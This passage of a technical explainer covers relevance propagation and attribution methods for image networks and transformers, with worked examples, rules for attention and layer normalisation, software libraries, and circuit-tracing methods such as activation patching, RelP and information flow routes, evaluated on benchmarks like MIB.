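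Gibaru and Nyiri illustrate the method on a different small network, with inputs i₁ = 1 and i₂ = 1:

- h₁ = ReLU(i₁ + 2i₂) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(−i₁ + i₂ + 1) = 1
- score = h₁ + 2h₂ + i₁ = 6

The last term is a direct connection from i₁ to the output. Under the z+ rule, the relevance divides as follows:

| Route | i₁ | i₂ | Bias node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through h₁ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| through h₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
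| direct connection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ordinary map | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Each of the first two rows is a CRP map. Each column shows which routes carry the evidence from one input. We can compute the column for i₂ directly by starting with 1 at i₂ and 0 elsewhere. The potential of h₁ is 2/3, because i₂ supplies 2 of its 3 points. The potential of h₂ is 1/2, because i₂ and the bias supply one positive point each. Multiplying these potentials by the relevances of h₁ and h₂, which are 3 and 2, gives 2 and 1. These add up to the 3 points of i₂ in the ordinary map.

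The hidden units carry only 1 of the 2 points of i₁, and the direct connection carries the other. The column adds up to the region's relevance only when it covers a set of units or connections that every route from the region crosses exactly once. A whole convolutional layer of VGG-16 meets this condition, but a layer that some connections skip does not.

Gibaru and Nyiri also rescale the column to add up to the whole score, which sends 4 points through h₁ and 2 through h₂. They call this flow a Schrödinger bridge, after a problem about the most likely movement of particles between two observed distributions. The rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the channels.

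### Heads and bodies in 200 pet photographs

They applied the method to VGG-16 on 200 photographs of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, which marks the outline of each animal and a box around its head. The head region consists of the animal's pixels inside a slightly enlarged box, so that it includes the ears. With the z+ rule, the median photograph divides like this:

| Region | Share of the image | Share of the class score |
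|---|---|---|
| head | 21% | 42% |
| body | 26% | 22% |
| background | 49% | 18% |
| bias nodes | – | 17% |

The head received more relevance per unit of area than the body in 198 of the 200 photographs, and 2.5 times as much in the median photograph. Half of the head's relevance passed through only 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 65 of 512 in an earlier layer. The ten leading channels for the head drew 76% of their relevance from the head, which accounted for 51% of the relevance in the pixel map as a whole. Only three of these ten were also among the ten leading channels for the body.

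The result was similar under both rules. With the activity-weighted alpha rule, the head still carried 42% of the score, and half of its relevance passed through 31 channels instead of 24. But both rules follow relevance without negative messages, so their agreement is weak evidence that a signed rule would give a similar result.

The sample was also selective. Gibaru and Nyiri examined 581 photographs and dropped 257 because cropping had cut into the head, and 98 more because the head or body was too small. They also kept only photographs for which VGG-16 predicted a cat or dog class. The percentages therefore apply to well-framed pets that the network classified as cats or dogs.

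The z+ rule also limits what can be concluded. In Gibaru and Nyiri's earlier test, its pixel maps hardly changed when they explained the second-ranked class. The 24 channels may therefore carry evidence for pets with that kind of head rather than for the predicted breed specifically. Gibaru and Nyiri caution that the shares "are not a causal test of the units". A causal test would switch off the 24 channels and compare the drop in score with the drop from switching off 24 others. The photograph of the safe shows that the result can't be assumed in advance.

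### Measuring the flow in bits

All the numbers so far are parts of a class score. Information bottleneck attribution, the method of Schulz and colleagues, instead measures how much of a layer's information the network needs to recognise the class. It leaves the network's weights alone and replaces each activation R in one hidden layer with a mixture of signal and noise:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

Here ε is random noise with the mean and variance that the unit has over many images. With λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and with λ = 0 only noise reaches the next layer. The method then searches for the values of λ, one per unit, that minimise

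L = L_CE + β · L_I

The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the network gives the class a high probability. The second term estimates how much information Z still carries about R. β weights this second term, so a higher β lets fewer bits through.

For each unit, the estimate compares the distribution of Z on this image with the distribution of pure noise. The measure is relative entropy, also known as KL divergence. For normally distributed noise it comes to

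−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²r²) / 2 − 1/2

where r is the number of standard deviations by which the activation differs from its mean. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. At λ = 0 it is zero. At λ = 0.5, an activation two standard deviations from the mean counts for 1.18 bits, and an average one for 0.46. The number thus depends on how unusual the activation is, as well as on how much of it passes.

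The search begins with λ at about 0.993 everywhere, so almost everything passes. Each map takes ten optimisation steps with ten noisy copies of the image per step, or 100 runs of the network. Schulz and colleagues smooth λ across neighbouring positions, because pooling and convolutions that skip positions otherwise leave a grid pattern. They then add up the bits over all channels at each position and enlarge the result to the size of the image. They also trained a second network to predict λ, which produces a map much faster, but they recommend optimising λ separately for each image.

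The estimate treats the units as independent, although neighbouring units share information, so it can overstate the information but not understate it. Zero bits in a region therefore guarantees that the network can recognise the class without it. A region with two bits doesn't contribute twice as much to the score as a region with one. The map has no negative values, and a region that counts against the class tends to lose its information, because noise there makes the class more probable. After the search, the network usually gives the class a probability close to 1.

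If a photograph contains several objects of the same class, one may be enough for recognition, and the method may discard the evidence from the others. Its maps also vary slightly between runs because the noise is random.

In 2020, Schulz and colleagues tested their method on VGG-16 by selecting as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the box around the object contained, then measuring the share that lay inside the box. The share was 59% for their method and 44% for the better of two LRP settings. This shows that the maps concentrate on the object a person would point to, but the network may not have relied on that object.

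Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute unit for comparisons across images and models, but the total depends on β and on the layer that receives the noise. In their ResNet-50 example, setting β to 1,000 divided by the number of units in the layer removed all information and brought the class probability to zero. Comparing two images therefore requires the same layer and the same β, and a map in bits should be labelled with both.

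## Propagating relevance through attention, normalisation and residual connections

The propagation rules described so far suit networks in which each unit sums activations using fixed weights and then applies a ReLU. Transformers also multiply activations by one another and divide them by their spread. Rules that conserve relevance in VGG-16 can lose or inflate it at these steps.

### Inside a transformer block

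A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which applies two ordinary layers to each token separately.

The attention part consists of several heads. A head computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with every token's key, and a softmax turns these matches into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The head's output for the token is the average of all the values, weighted by attention:

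A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) and O = AV

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of a key vector.

Both parts of the block also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. A residual connection then adds each part's input to its output. The MLP often uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that can output small negative values.

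We can follow the relevance by hand in an attention head whose queries, keys and values are single numbers. Suppose a token's query is 1 and it attends to two tokens with keys 1.10 and 0. Multiplying the query by each key gives scores of 1.10 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 4 and 0, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. Suppose the output's relevance is also 3.

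### Where the ReLU rules fail

Gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 in a ReLU network, counts a product more than once. When an attention weight of 0.75 multiplies a value of 4, the product changes with either factor, so the value receives the full 3 and the attention weight receives relevance as well. Through the softmax, the query and the key receive 0.82 each. The total is 4.65, although there was only 3 to distribute.

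*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) derives the size of this error. For centred inputs, it is twice the covariance between the matches and the vectors that the head averages, multiplied by the gradient at the output. In the small head, that covariance is 0.82. Heads that attend to tokens with unusual values therefore get too much or too little weight in the map.

Layer normalisation has the opposite effect. If we double all the numbers in a centred vector, the standard deviation doubles too and the output stays the same. Gradient times input therefore finds almost nothing to distribute. Ali and colleagues proved that the relevance before and after the layer satisfies

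Σ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var / (Var + ε)) · Σ R(yᵢ)

Here Var is the variance of the vector and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through. Large positive and negative values may remain, but they cancel when summed.

The softmax is another problem because it returns 1/N for each of N tokens even when every match score is zero, so part of each attention weight doesn't come from the match scores. According to *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), earlier versions of LRP for transformers applied standard rules to the softmax and could become numerically unstable. Residual connections are also a problem because they add two terms that can cancel or both be negative.

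### Treating weights and factors as constants

Ali and colleagues avoid the first two errors by treating the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants during the backward pass. Both layers then become weighted sums with fixed weights, and LRP-0 applies to them:

- attention: R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) · R(yⱼ)
- layer normalisation: R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢcᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖcₖⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the weight with which token j attends to token i. The coefficient cᵢⱼ, which subtracts the mean, is 1 − 1/N if i = j and −1/N otherwise. The standard deviation cancels because it appears in the numerator and denominator. In an ordinary transformer, the mean is taken over the N numbers in one token's vector, although Ali and colleagues describe N as the number of tokens.

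Layer normalisation turns the vector (3, 1), which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, into (1, −1). If the first output has a relevance of 2 and the second has none, the rule gives 1.5 × 2 = 3 to the first input and −0.5 × 2 = −1 to the second, which adds up to 2. Gradient times input gives zero to both inputs, because layer normalisation always turns the larger of two unequal numbers into 1 and the smaller into −1, however far apart they are.

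The method takes little programming. PyTorch's "detach" command makes the backward pass treat a quantity as constant. After adding it to every attention head and layer normalisation, the user runs gradient times input as usual.

The drawback is that queries and keys get no relevance. In the small head, all 3 points go to the value. But if the first key were 0 instead of 1.10, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would fall from 3 to 2, so the key accounts for 1 of the 3 points. A token that matters only because it directs attention to another token can therefore be missing from the map.

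*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) also notes that early implementations of this method applied LRP rules only in the attention part and passed an ordinary gradient through the MLP's activation function. The resulting maps do not conserve relevance in the MLP either, so anyone reusing old code should check for this.

### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues also send relevance through the attention weights. Their method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors:

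R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

The value Vᵢₚ receives the same terms, summed over j instead of p. For the softmax, with matches xᵢ and weights sᵢ, the rule is

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) sets out the order of the steps. In the small head, they run:

1. The product 0.75 × 4 has a relevance of 3, so the attention weight and the value get 1.5 each.
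2. The softmax rule gives the match 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41. The other 1.09 goes to a hidden bias.
3. The match is itself a product, so the query and the key get 0.21 each.

| Method | Value | Query | Key | Hidden bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient times input | 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | – | 4.65 |
| attention weights constant | 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.09 | 3 |

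The hidden bias represents the part of the softmax that its inputs do not explain. Achtibat and colleagues count the relevance assigned to it as preserved, consistent with the bias nodes of Bach and colleagues, but this relevance never reaches a token. In the small head it is more than a third of the output, so a user who reports the bias share should include it.

The softmax rule is gradient times input for that one layer. The equal split halves the relevance twice, so the query and key keep a quarter of their earlier 0.82. Software can therefore compute AttnLRP in a single backward pass by multiplying an input by a modified gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does this for time-series forecasting models.

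One argument for the equal split uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every order of adding the factors. A product is zero if either factor is zero, so neither factor contributes anything alone, and the formula gives half to each. But this treats an attention weight of zero as "absent", and a softmax never outputs zero. If the baseline for the weight is instead 0.5, the weight the small head would use if it had no preference, the same formula gives 0.5 to the weight and 2.5 to the value.

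The split also depends on how the software groups a longer product. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, computing 2 × 3 first gives the factors 2, 3 and 4 relevance of 6, 6 and 12. Computing 3 × 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. The softmax fixes the order in ordinary attention, but some models omit the softmax and can multiply the queries, keys and values in either order, so two programs that compute the same function can produce different relevance maps.

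For the remaining layers, Achtibat and colleagues use familiar rules. They apply the epsilon rule to linear layers, except in vision transformers, where they use the gamma rule to reduce visible noise. An activation function such as GELU has only one input, so it passes its relevance on unchanged.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to hidden units, which can guide interventions. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", Achtibat and colleagues found MLP units associated with cold, with dry climates and with sweets. Disabling the first and activating one of the others changed the model's answer from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store". The intervention shows that these units can change the output, which relevance values alone would not establish.

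In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token through a few selected sub-networks, called experts. This adds a further difficulty because, as Gibaru and Nyiri point out, the output itself can jump when the router switches experts. In their example, one expert computes 2z − 1 for negative z and another computes z + 1 for positive z, so the output jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. A relevance map explains the experts in use but doesn't show how close the router was to choosing others. AttnLRP's experiments include a mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 8x7b.

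### Attention maps and rollout

Many people still explain transformers by plotting their attention weights. These show which positions a head attended to, but they are the same for every class and leave out the values and the MLPs. Sarpong and Commey summarise the further objection that quite different weights can lead to nearly the same prediction, so the weights don't identify what produced it.

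Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

rollout = Π (A + I) / 2, taken over all layers

Suppose the attending token in the small head is the second one. Rollout changes its row of weights from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.375 and 0.625. If the first value were −4 instead of 4, the output would change from 3 to −3 but the new weights would be the same, so rollout doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

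Chefer, Gur and Wolf made rollout class-specific in 2021. Their first version weighted the attention matrices by a combination of gradients and LRP-like relevances. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this weighting approximates an average of squared relevances, which no longer add up to the class score. In a second version, Chefer and colleagues dropped the relevances and kept only the positive part of attention times gradient, which worked better for attention between two different sequences. That version can't show evidence against the class, and neither version assigns relevance to units in the MLPs.

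### How the methods compare in tests

Ali and colleagues compared the methods by starting from an empty input and adding parts of the original input, from most to least relevant. They recorded the average probability of the correct class along the way, so a higher number is better. IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews, and the MNIST images are handwritten digits divided into patches.

| Order of adding parts | IMDB | SST-2 | MNIST |
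|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.324 |
| attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.358 |
| Chefer and colleagues, second version | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.426 |
| gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.942 |
| attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.942 |
| normalisation factors constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.947 |
| both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.948 |

Nearly all of the improvement over gradient times input came from the normalisation rule. Treating only the attention weights as constant made little difference and gave a slightly worse result on IMDB. Rollout barely beat a random order on MNIST, where it put much of its weight on the background.

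They also checked conservation directly. With both rules, the scores in each map added up to the model's output, apart from small errors that they attribute to biases. With gradient times input on MNIST, the sum tended to fall as the output rose.

Ali and colleagues also looked for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. They compared how relevant different names were to the difference between the model's positive and negative outputs. Male and female names had similar relevance distributions. The names "lee", "barry" and "coen" contributed most strongly to a positive rating, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" contributed to a negative one. Ali and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards Western names. The evidence is weak, since a name in a film review often belongs to a director or an actor, and the model may have learned how reviewers rated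 that person's films.

Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP produces more faithful maps than the alternatives on vision transformers and on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) independently tested AttnLRP on ViT-b-16, a vision transformer. They blurred an image four patches at a time, once starting with the most relevant patches and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the map better separates important patches from unimportant ones.

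| Map for ViT-b-16 | Area between curves |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.46 |
| DynamicLRP, by Lee and Millan Arias | 1.46 |
| integrated gradients | 0.10 |
| gradient times input | −0.003 |
| random | −0.023 |

The gap is very large, but it does not show that the softmax rule helps. Lee and Millan Arias reached the same 1.46 with their own software while skipping the softmax and sending relevance only through the values. They also name different image sets for this test in their text and table.

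They cite an AttnLRP result on SQuADv2, a set of questions about short texts, in which the most relevant token was inside the correct answer in 94% of cases. Their own software reached 95% with Flan-T5-large and 94% with RoBERTa-large, two language models trained for this task. These models answer by locating a passage in the text, so a high score partly reflects the form of the task. The test does not show whether the map also highlights the words that led the model to the passage.

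Newer papers take different approaches. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* adopts the AttnLRP rules unchanged. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE (Wróbel et al., 2026), which again treats attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants and follows only the values. Explaining why a head attended to a token requires relevance for queries and keys, but following only the values may be enough to map which tokens supplied the content.

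### Relevance that belongs to positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that explanations of transformers have lacked positional attribution. Where relevance can be lost depends on how the model encodes positions.

Some models add a position vector to each word's input vector. Suppose the word contributes 3 and the position contributes 1 to one entry of the combined vector, and that entry has a relevance of 4. LRP-0 assigns 3 to the word and 1 to the position. If the map shows only the word's share, a quarter of the relevance is missing. Ali and colleagues stop at the combined vectors, which preserves the total but makes it impossible to tell whether a word mattered because of its meaning or its position.

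Other models use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Position then affects the output only through the attention weights, so a method that treats these weights as constants gives position no relevance, even if the model attended to a word only because it came directly before another.

### What happens in ConvNeXt-Tiny

ConvNeXt-Tiny is an image network without attention, but its 18 blocks have the other components: layer normalisation, GELU and residual connections. Gibaru and Nyiri's experiments on it therefore show how these components affect relevance without attention.

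Without its fallback, the z+ rule lost 45% of the class score, all of it at residual sums. If a block's input is −2 and its branch adds −1, the sum of −3 has no positive contribution to which the rule can assign relevance. With the fallback, the rule conserves the score.

LRP-0 conserved the score, but its maps no longer matched gradient times input. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.12, where 1 would mean identical pixel rankings. One reason is that GELU's slope at an input of −1 is −0.08, but LRP-0 uses the ratio of output to input, which is 0.16, so the two methods pass on signals of opposite sign. The other reason is that Gibaru and Nyiri treat the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constant, while the gradient includes its dependence on the input.

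The difference also affected faithfulness. In a blurring test like the one for ViT-b-16, LRP-0 scored 0.216 and gradient times input scored 0.063. This agrees with Ali and colleagues' finding that the normalisation rule matters most, although GELU also contributed here. The z+ rule with the fallback also scored 0.216, and the activity-weighted alpha rule scored highest, at 0.249.

Cancelling terms need a different remedy. If the input is 5 and the branch adds −4, LRP-0 splits a relevance of 1 into 5 and −4, and the next residual sum can enlarge these values again. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) is one attempt to develop a form of LRP that conserves relevance in an image network with residual connections.

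### Software by module and by operation

Most LRP software attaches a rule to each module, a ready-made layer such as a convolution or a normalisation. For example, the PyTorch library Zennit intercepts the backward pass at each module and replaces the gradient with relevance. The user chooses which rule applies to each kind of module.

LXT, the library for AttnLRP, builds on Zennit. Its documentation, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, offers a quick start for LLaMA and other models, and a slower version that spells out the mathematics and is useful for checking a result. As of December 2025, Lee and Millan Arias list support for Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. Each model needs its own modified copy of the model's code, so LXT can't support a new architecture until someone writes one.

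Lee and Millan Arias's DynamicLRP works one level lower, on elementary operations such as additions and matrix products. PyTorch records these operations as a graph during every forward pass to compute gradients. DynamicLRP has a propagation rule for each of 47 operations and follows this graph backwards, so it needs no changes to the model.

The graph doesn't store everything that LRP needs. The gradient of a sum a + b is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch has no reason to keep a and b, but LRP must know them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP solves this with a placeholder called a promise:

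1. At the addition, it postpones the division and continues down the graph.
2. When it reaches an operation that did store its values, it recomputes a and b from there.
3. It then divides the relevance and applies the rules for the operations that it passed on the way.

Residual connections can block this process because two branches may each wait for the other. When this happens, DynamicLRP searches ahead along a branch for the stored values before the relevance arrives.

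Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 architectures, including language models, the speech model Whisper, and Mamba, a language model without attention. They report rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the graphs, or 99.92%, although the rows of their table add up to 30,840 of 30,865, also 99.92%. Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 are in Mamba and one is in the speech model Wav2Vec2.

Coverage means only that a rule exists for an operation. For a sum, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the terms. If the sum of 5 and −4 has a relevance of 1, the first term receives 0.56 and the second receives 0.44. This prevents the relevance values from growing, but Bach and colleagues gave this division as a bad example because a term that lowers the result appears as evidence for it.

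| Network and software | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-b-16, AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| ViT-b-16, DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| VGG-16, Zennit | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG-16, DynamicLRP | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |

DynamicLRP keeps the whole graph, so it needs more memory than Zennit or LXT on networks those libraries already support. Lee and Millan Arias describe it as practical for models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, far smaller than leading language models. For an unusual architecture, DynamicLRP saves the work of writing rules, but the user should still check how it treats sums, products and the softmax before interpreting the signs in the map.

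## Tracing routes between components of language models

A relevance map over a prompt shows which tokens raised or lowered a language model's output, but not which parts of the model carried their influence. The methods in this section score the model's components, such as attention heads, MLPs or single hidden units, and the connections (edges) between them. A circuit is a small set of components and edges that accounts for one behaviour.

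The best-known example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues explained this behaviour in GPT-2 small with a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) recounts.

### Activation patching

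Activation patching tests a component by giving it the activation it would have had on a different prompt:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output, usually the score of the right token minus the score of a wrong one.
2. Run it on a contrast prompt, which has a different answer, and store the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one.
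4. Record how much the output changed.

The contrast prompt acts as the baseline. It supplies an activation that the component takes on a real input, which zero may not be.

In the small network, let (2, 1) be the original input and (0, 1) the contrast. The hidden activations are 3 and 4 on the original and 0 and 2 on the contrast. Score A starts at 2, and patching gives:

- h₁: 2 × 0 − 4 = −4, an effect of −6
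- h₂: 2 × 3 − 2 = 4, an effect of +2
- x₁: a score of −2, an effect of −4

The effects of h₁ and h₂ add up to the effect of x₁ because the output layer is linear. In a deep network, the effects of separate patches generally don't add up this way.

The drawback is the compute required, because every component needs its own run of the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion hidden units in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a 1,024-token prompt, counting each unit once per token position. Even GPT-2 small has about 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

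### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the gradient:

estimated effect = (activation on the contrast − activation on the original) × gradient

If a component's activation is a vector, the method sums the products over its entries. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. With a contrast of zero, the result is gradient times input with the sign reversed.

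The estimate is exact for the hidden units of the small network, giving (0 − 3) × 2 = −6 for h₁ and (2 − 4) × (−1) = 2 for h₂. For x₁ it gives (0 − 2) × 3 = −6 instead of −4, because h₁ switches off as x₁ falls from 2 to 0. Swapping the two inputs increases the error. At (0, 1) the gradient for x₁ is −1, so the estimate for raising x₁ to 2 is −2, but the score actually rises by 4.

Researchers therefore have to state which prompt they patch into. Kramár and colleagues put activations from the contrast prompt into the original run, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) patches in the opposite direction.

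Kramár and colleagues describe two common ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. Suppose the first key in the small attention head is 10 instead of 1.10. Its attention weight is then almost exactly 1, and the output is almost 4. Patching the key to 0 lowers the weight to 0.5 and the output to 2. But the softmax is nearly flat at the original key, so the gradient gives an estimated drop of only 0.002. They correct this by recomputing the attention weights for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, which gives the correct drop of 2 in this example.

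The other problem is that a component's direct and indirect effects can cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute estimates. When they block the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate reflects the component's large direct effect.

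They tested attribution patching on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The prompts included IOI sentences, a question about which country a city is in, and a pair of unrelated texts. For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to find the most influential components, including those used to check its top candidates by activation patching. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives, such as patching random groups of components, and the two remedies generally improved it further. Checking the top candidates removes false positives, but it can't recover a component that the estimate ranked too low to be checked.

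Newer work tries to predict where the estimate fails. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) scores how reliable the estimate is for each attention head and adds a second-order correction where it is doubtful. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the others.

### Relevance patching

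Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference in activations but replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

estimated effect = (activation on the contrast − activation on the original) × ρ

LRP multiplies an activation by ρ to get its relevance. In a ReLU network under LRP-0, ρ is the gradient, so relevance patching (RelP) makes the same error for x₁ as attribution patching. Any improvement has to come from the other rules. For GPT-2, Jafari and colleagues treated the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constant and used the ratio of output to input for GELU. They used no special rule for attention.

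The normalisation rule can give a better estimate of a patch's effect than the gradient. For example, layer normalisation turns the vector (3, 1) into (1, −1). If patching replaces the vector with (1, 3), the first output falls from 1 to −1. The gradient predicts no change, but holding the standard deviation constant at 1 gives an estimate of −2, which is exact because both vectors have the same standard deviation. If the patch were (5, 1), the output would stay at 1, and the RelP estimate would be wrong by 1.

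Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, in which the contrast prompt swapped the two names. The table gives each estimate's correlation with activation patching for six of the eight models they tested, with attribution patching before the slash and RelP after it. The residual stream is the running sum that the residual connections carry from block to block.

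| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

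RelP came closer to activation patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models, all except the one for the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. The results are weakest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, which is a concern because activation patching takes the most compute on large models. A high correlation doesn't mean that the sizes are right, since estimates that were all half the true effects would still correlate perfectly with them. The prompts all came from three similar sentence templates.

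RelP also found circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where the model must choose between "like" and "likes". The units of these circuits were features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of mostly inactive units that are easier to interpret. RelP's circuits did about as well as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. About 100 features recovered most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 ordinary hidden units to recover half.

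Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 ordinary MLP units in Llama 3.1 8B recovered nearly all of the agreement behaviour. The circuit was this small mainly because they scored units inside the MLP, just after its activation function. Scoring the entries of the MLP's output vector gave circuits about 100 times larger. RelP then closed most of the remaining gap to sparse autoencoder features. Edges were harder to reduce, as recovering over 80% of the behaviour took about 100,000 of them.

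### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use neither a contrast prompt nor a backward pass. They rely on the fact that each vector y in a transformer's residual stream is a sum of vectors that the previous vector, the attention heads and the MLP supply. For each of these vectors z, they compute

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0)

where ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values in y. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026), which applies the method to models that write music, explains this as how much y shrinks when z is removed. Dividing each proximity by the total gives the importance of each edge. The graph then grows from the top:

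1. Start at the final vector of the last token.
2. Compute the importance of every edge that leads into it.
3. Keep the edges above a threshold, such as 0.04.
4. Repeat from the vectors at the lower ends of these edges, down to the input tokens.

For example, let y = (3, 1) be the sum of (4, 0) and (−1, 1). Removing (4, 0) lowers the total size from 4 to 2, so its proximity is 2. Removing (−1, 1) leaves the size at 4, so its proximity is zero, even though it supplies the whole second entry. The score also has no sign and isn't computed for a particular output token, so the method, like VisualBackProp, gives the same graph whether we want to explain "Mary" or "John".

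On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads that patching had already found. They also included several heads that were active on nearly every prompt. Most of these disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names. They report that their method took 5 seconds on 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, a search method based on activation patching.

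Ferrando and Voita argue that patching is fragile because its result depends on the contrast prompt. Their example is a task in which the model completes "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Earlier work used "01" as the contrast for the starting year, but a model still has to compare numbers to find one above 01. In their graphs, the heads for this task remained important with "01" and became less important with "00". This is a good reason to choose contrast prompts carefully, and it applies equally to their own comparisons.

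The method's main advantage is that it works on any text, whereas patching needs a suitable contrasting input for each sentence. Across 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2-7B, the pattern of important components differed between the first and later pieces of a word, and between different kinds of function words.

### A benchmark for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested whether the components a method selects can reproduce the behaviour together. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It keeps a circuit's edges as they are and gives every other edge its activation from a contrast prompt. The result is

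f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the difference between two token scores and "empty" means that every edge has its contrast activation. These papers call f faithfulness, but it measures a circuit rather than a map. At f = 1, the circuit gives the same score difference as the whole model. The benchmark computes f for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and reports the average distance from 1, so lower is better. The results for IOI were:

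| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| activation patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| the same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

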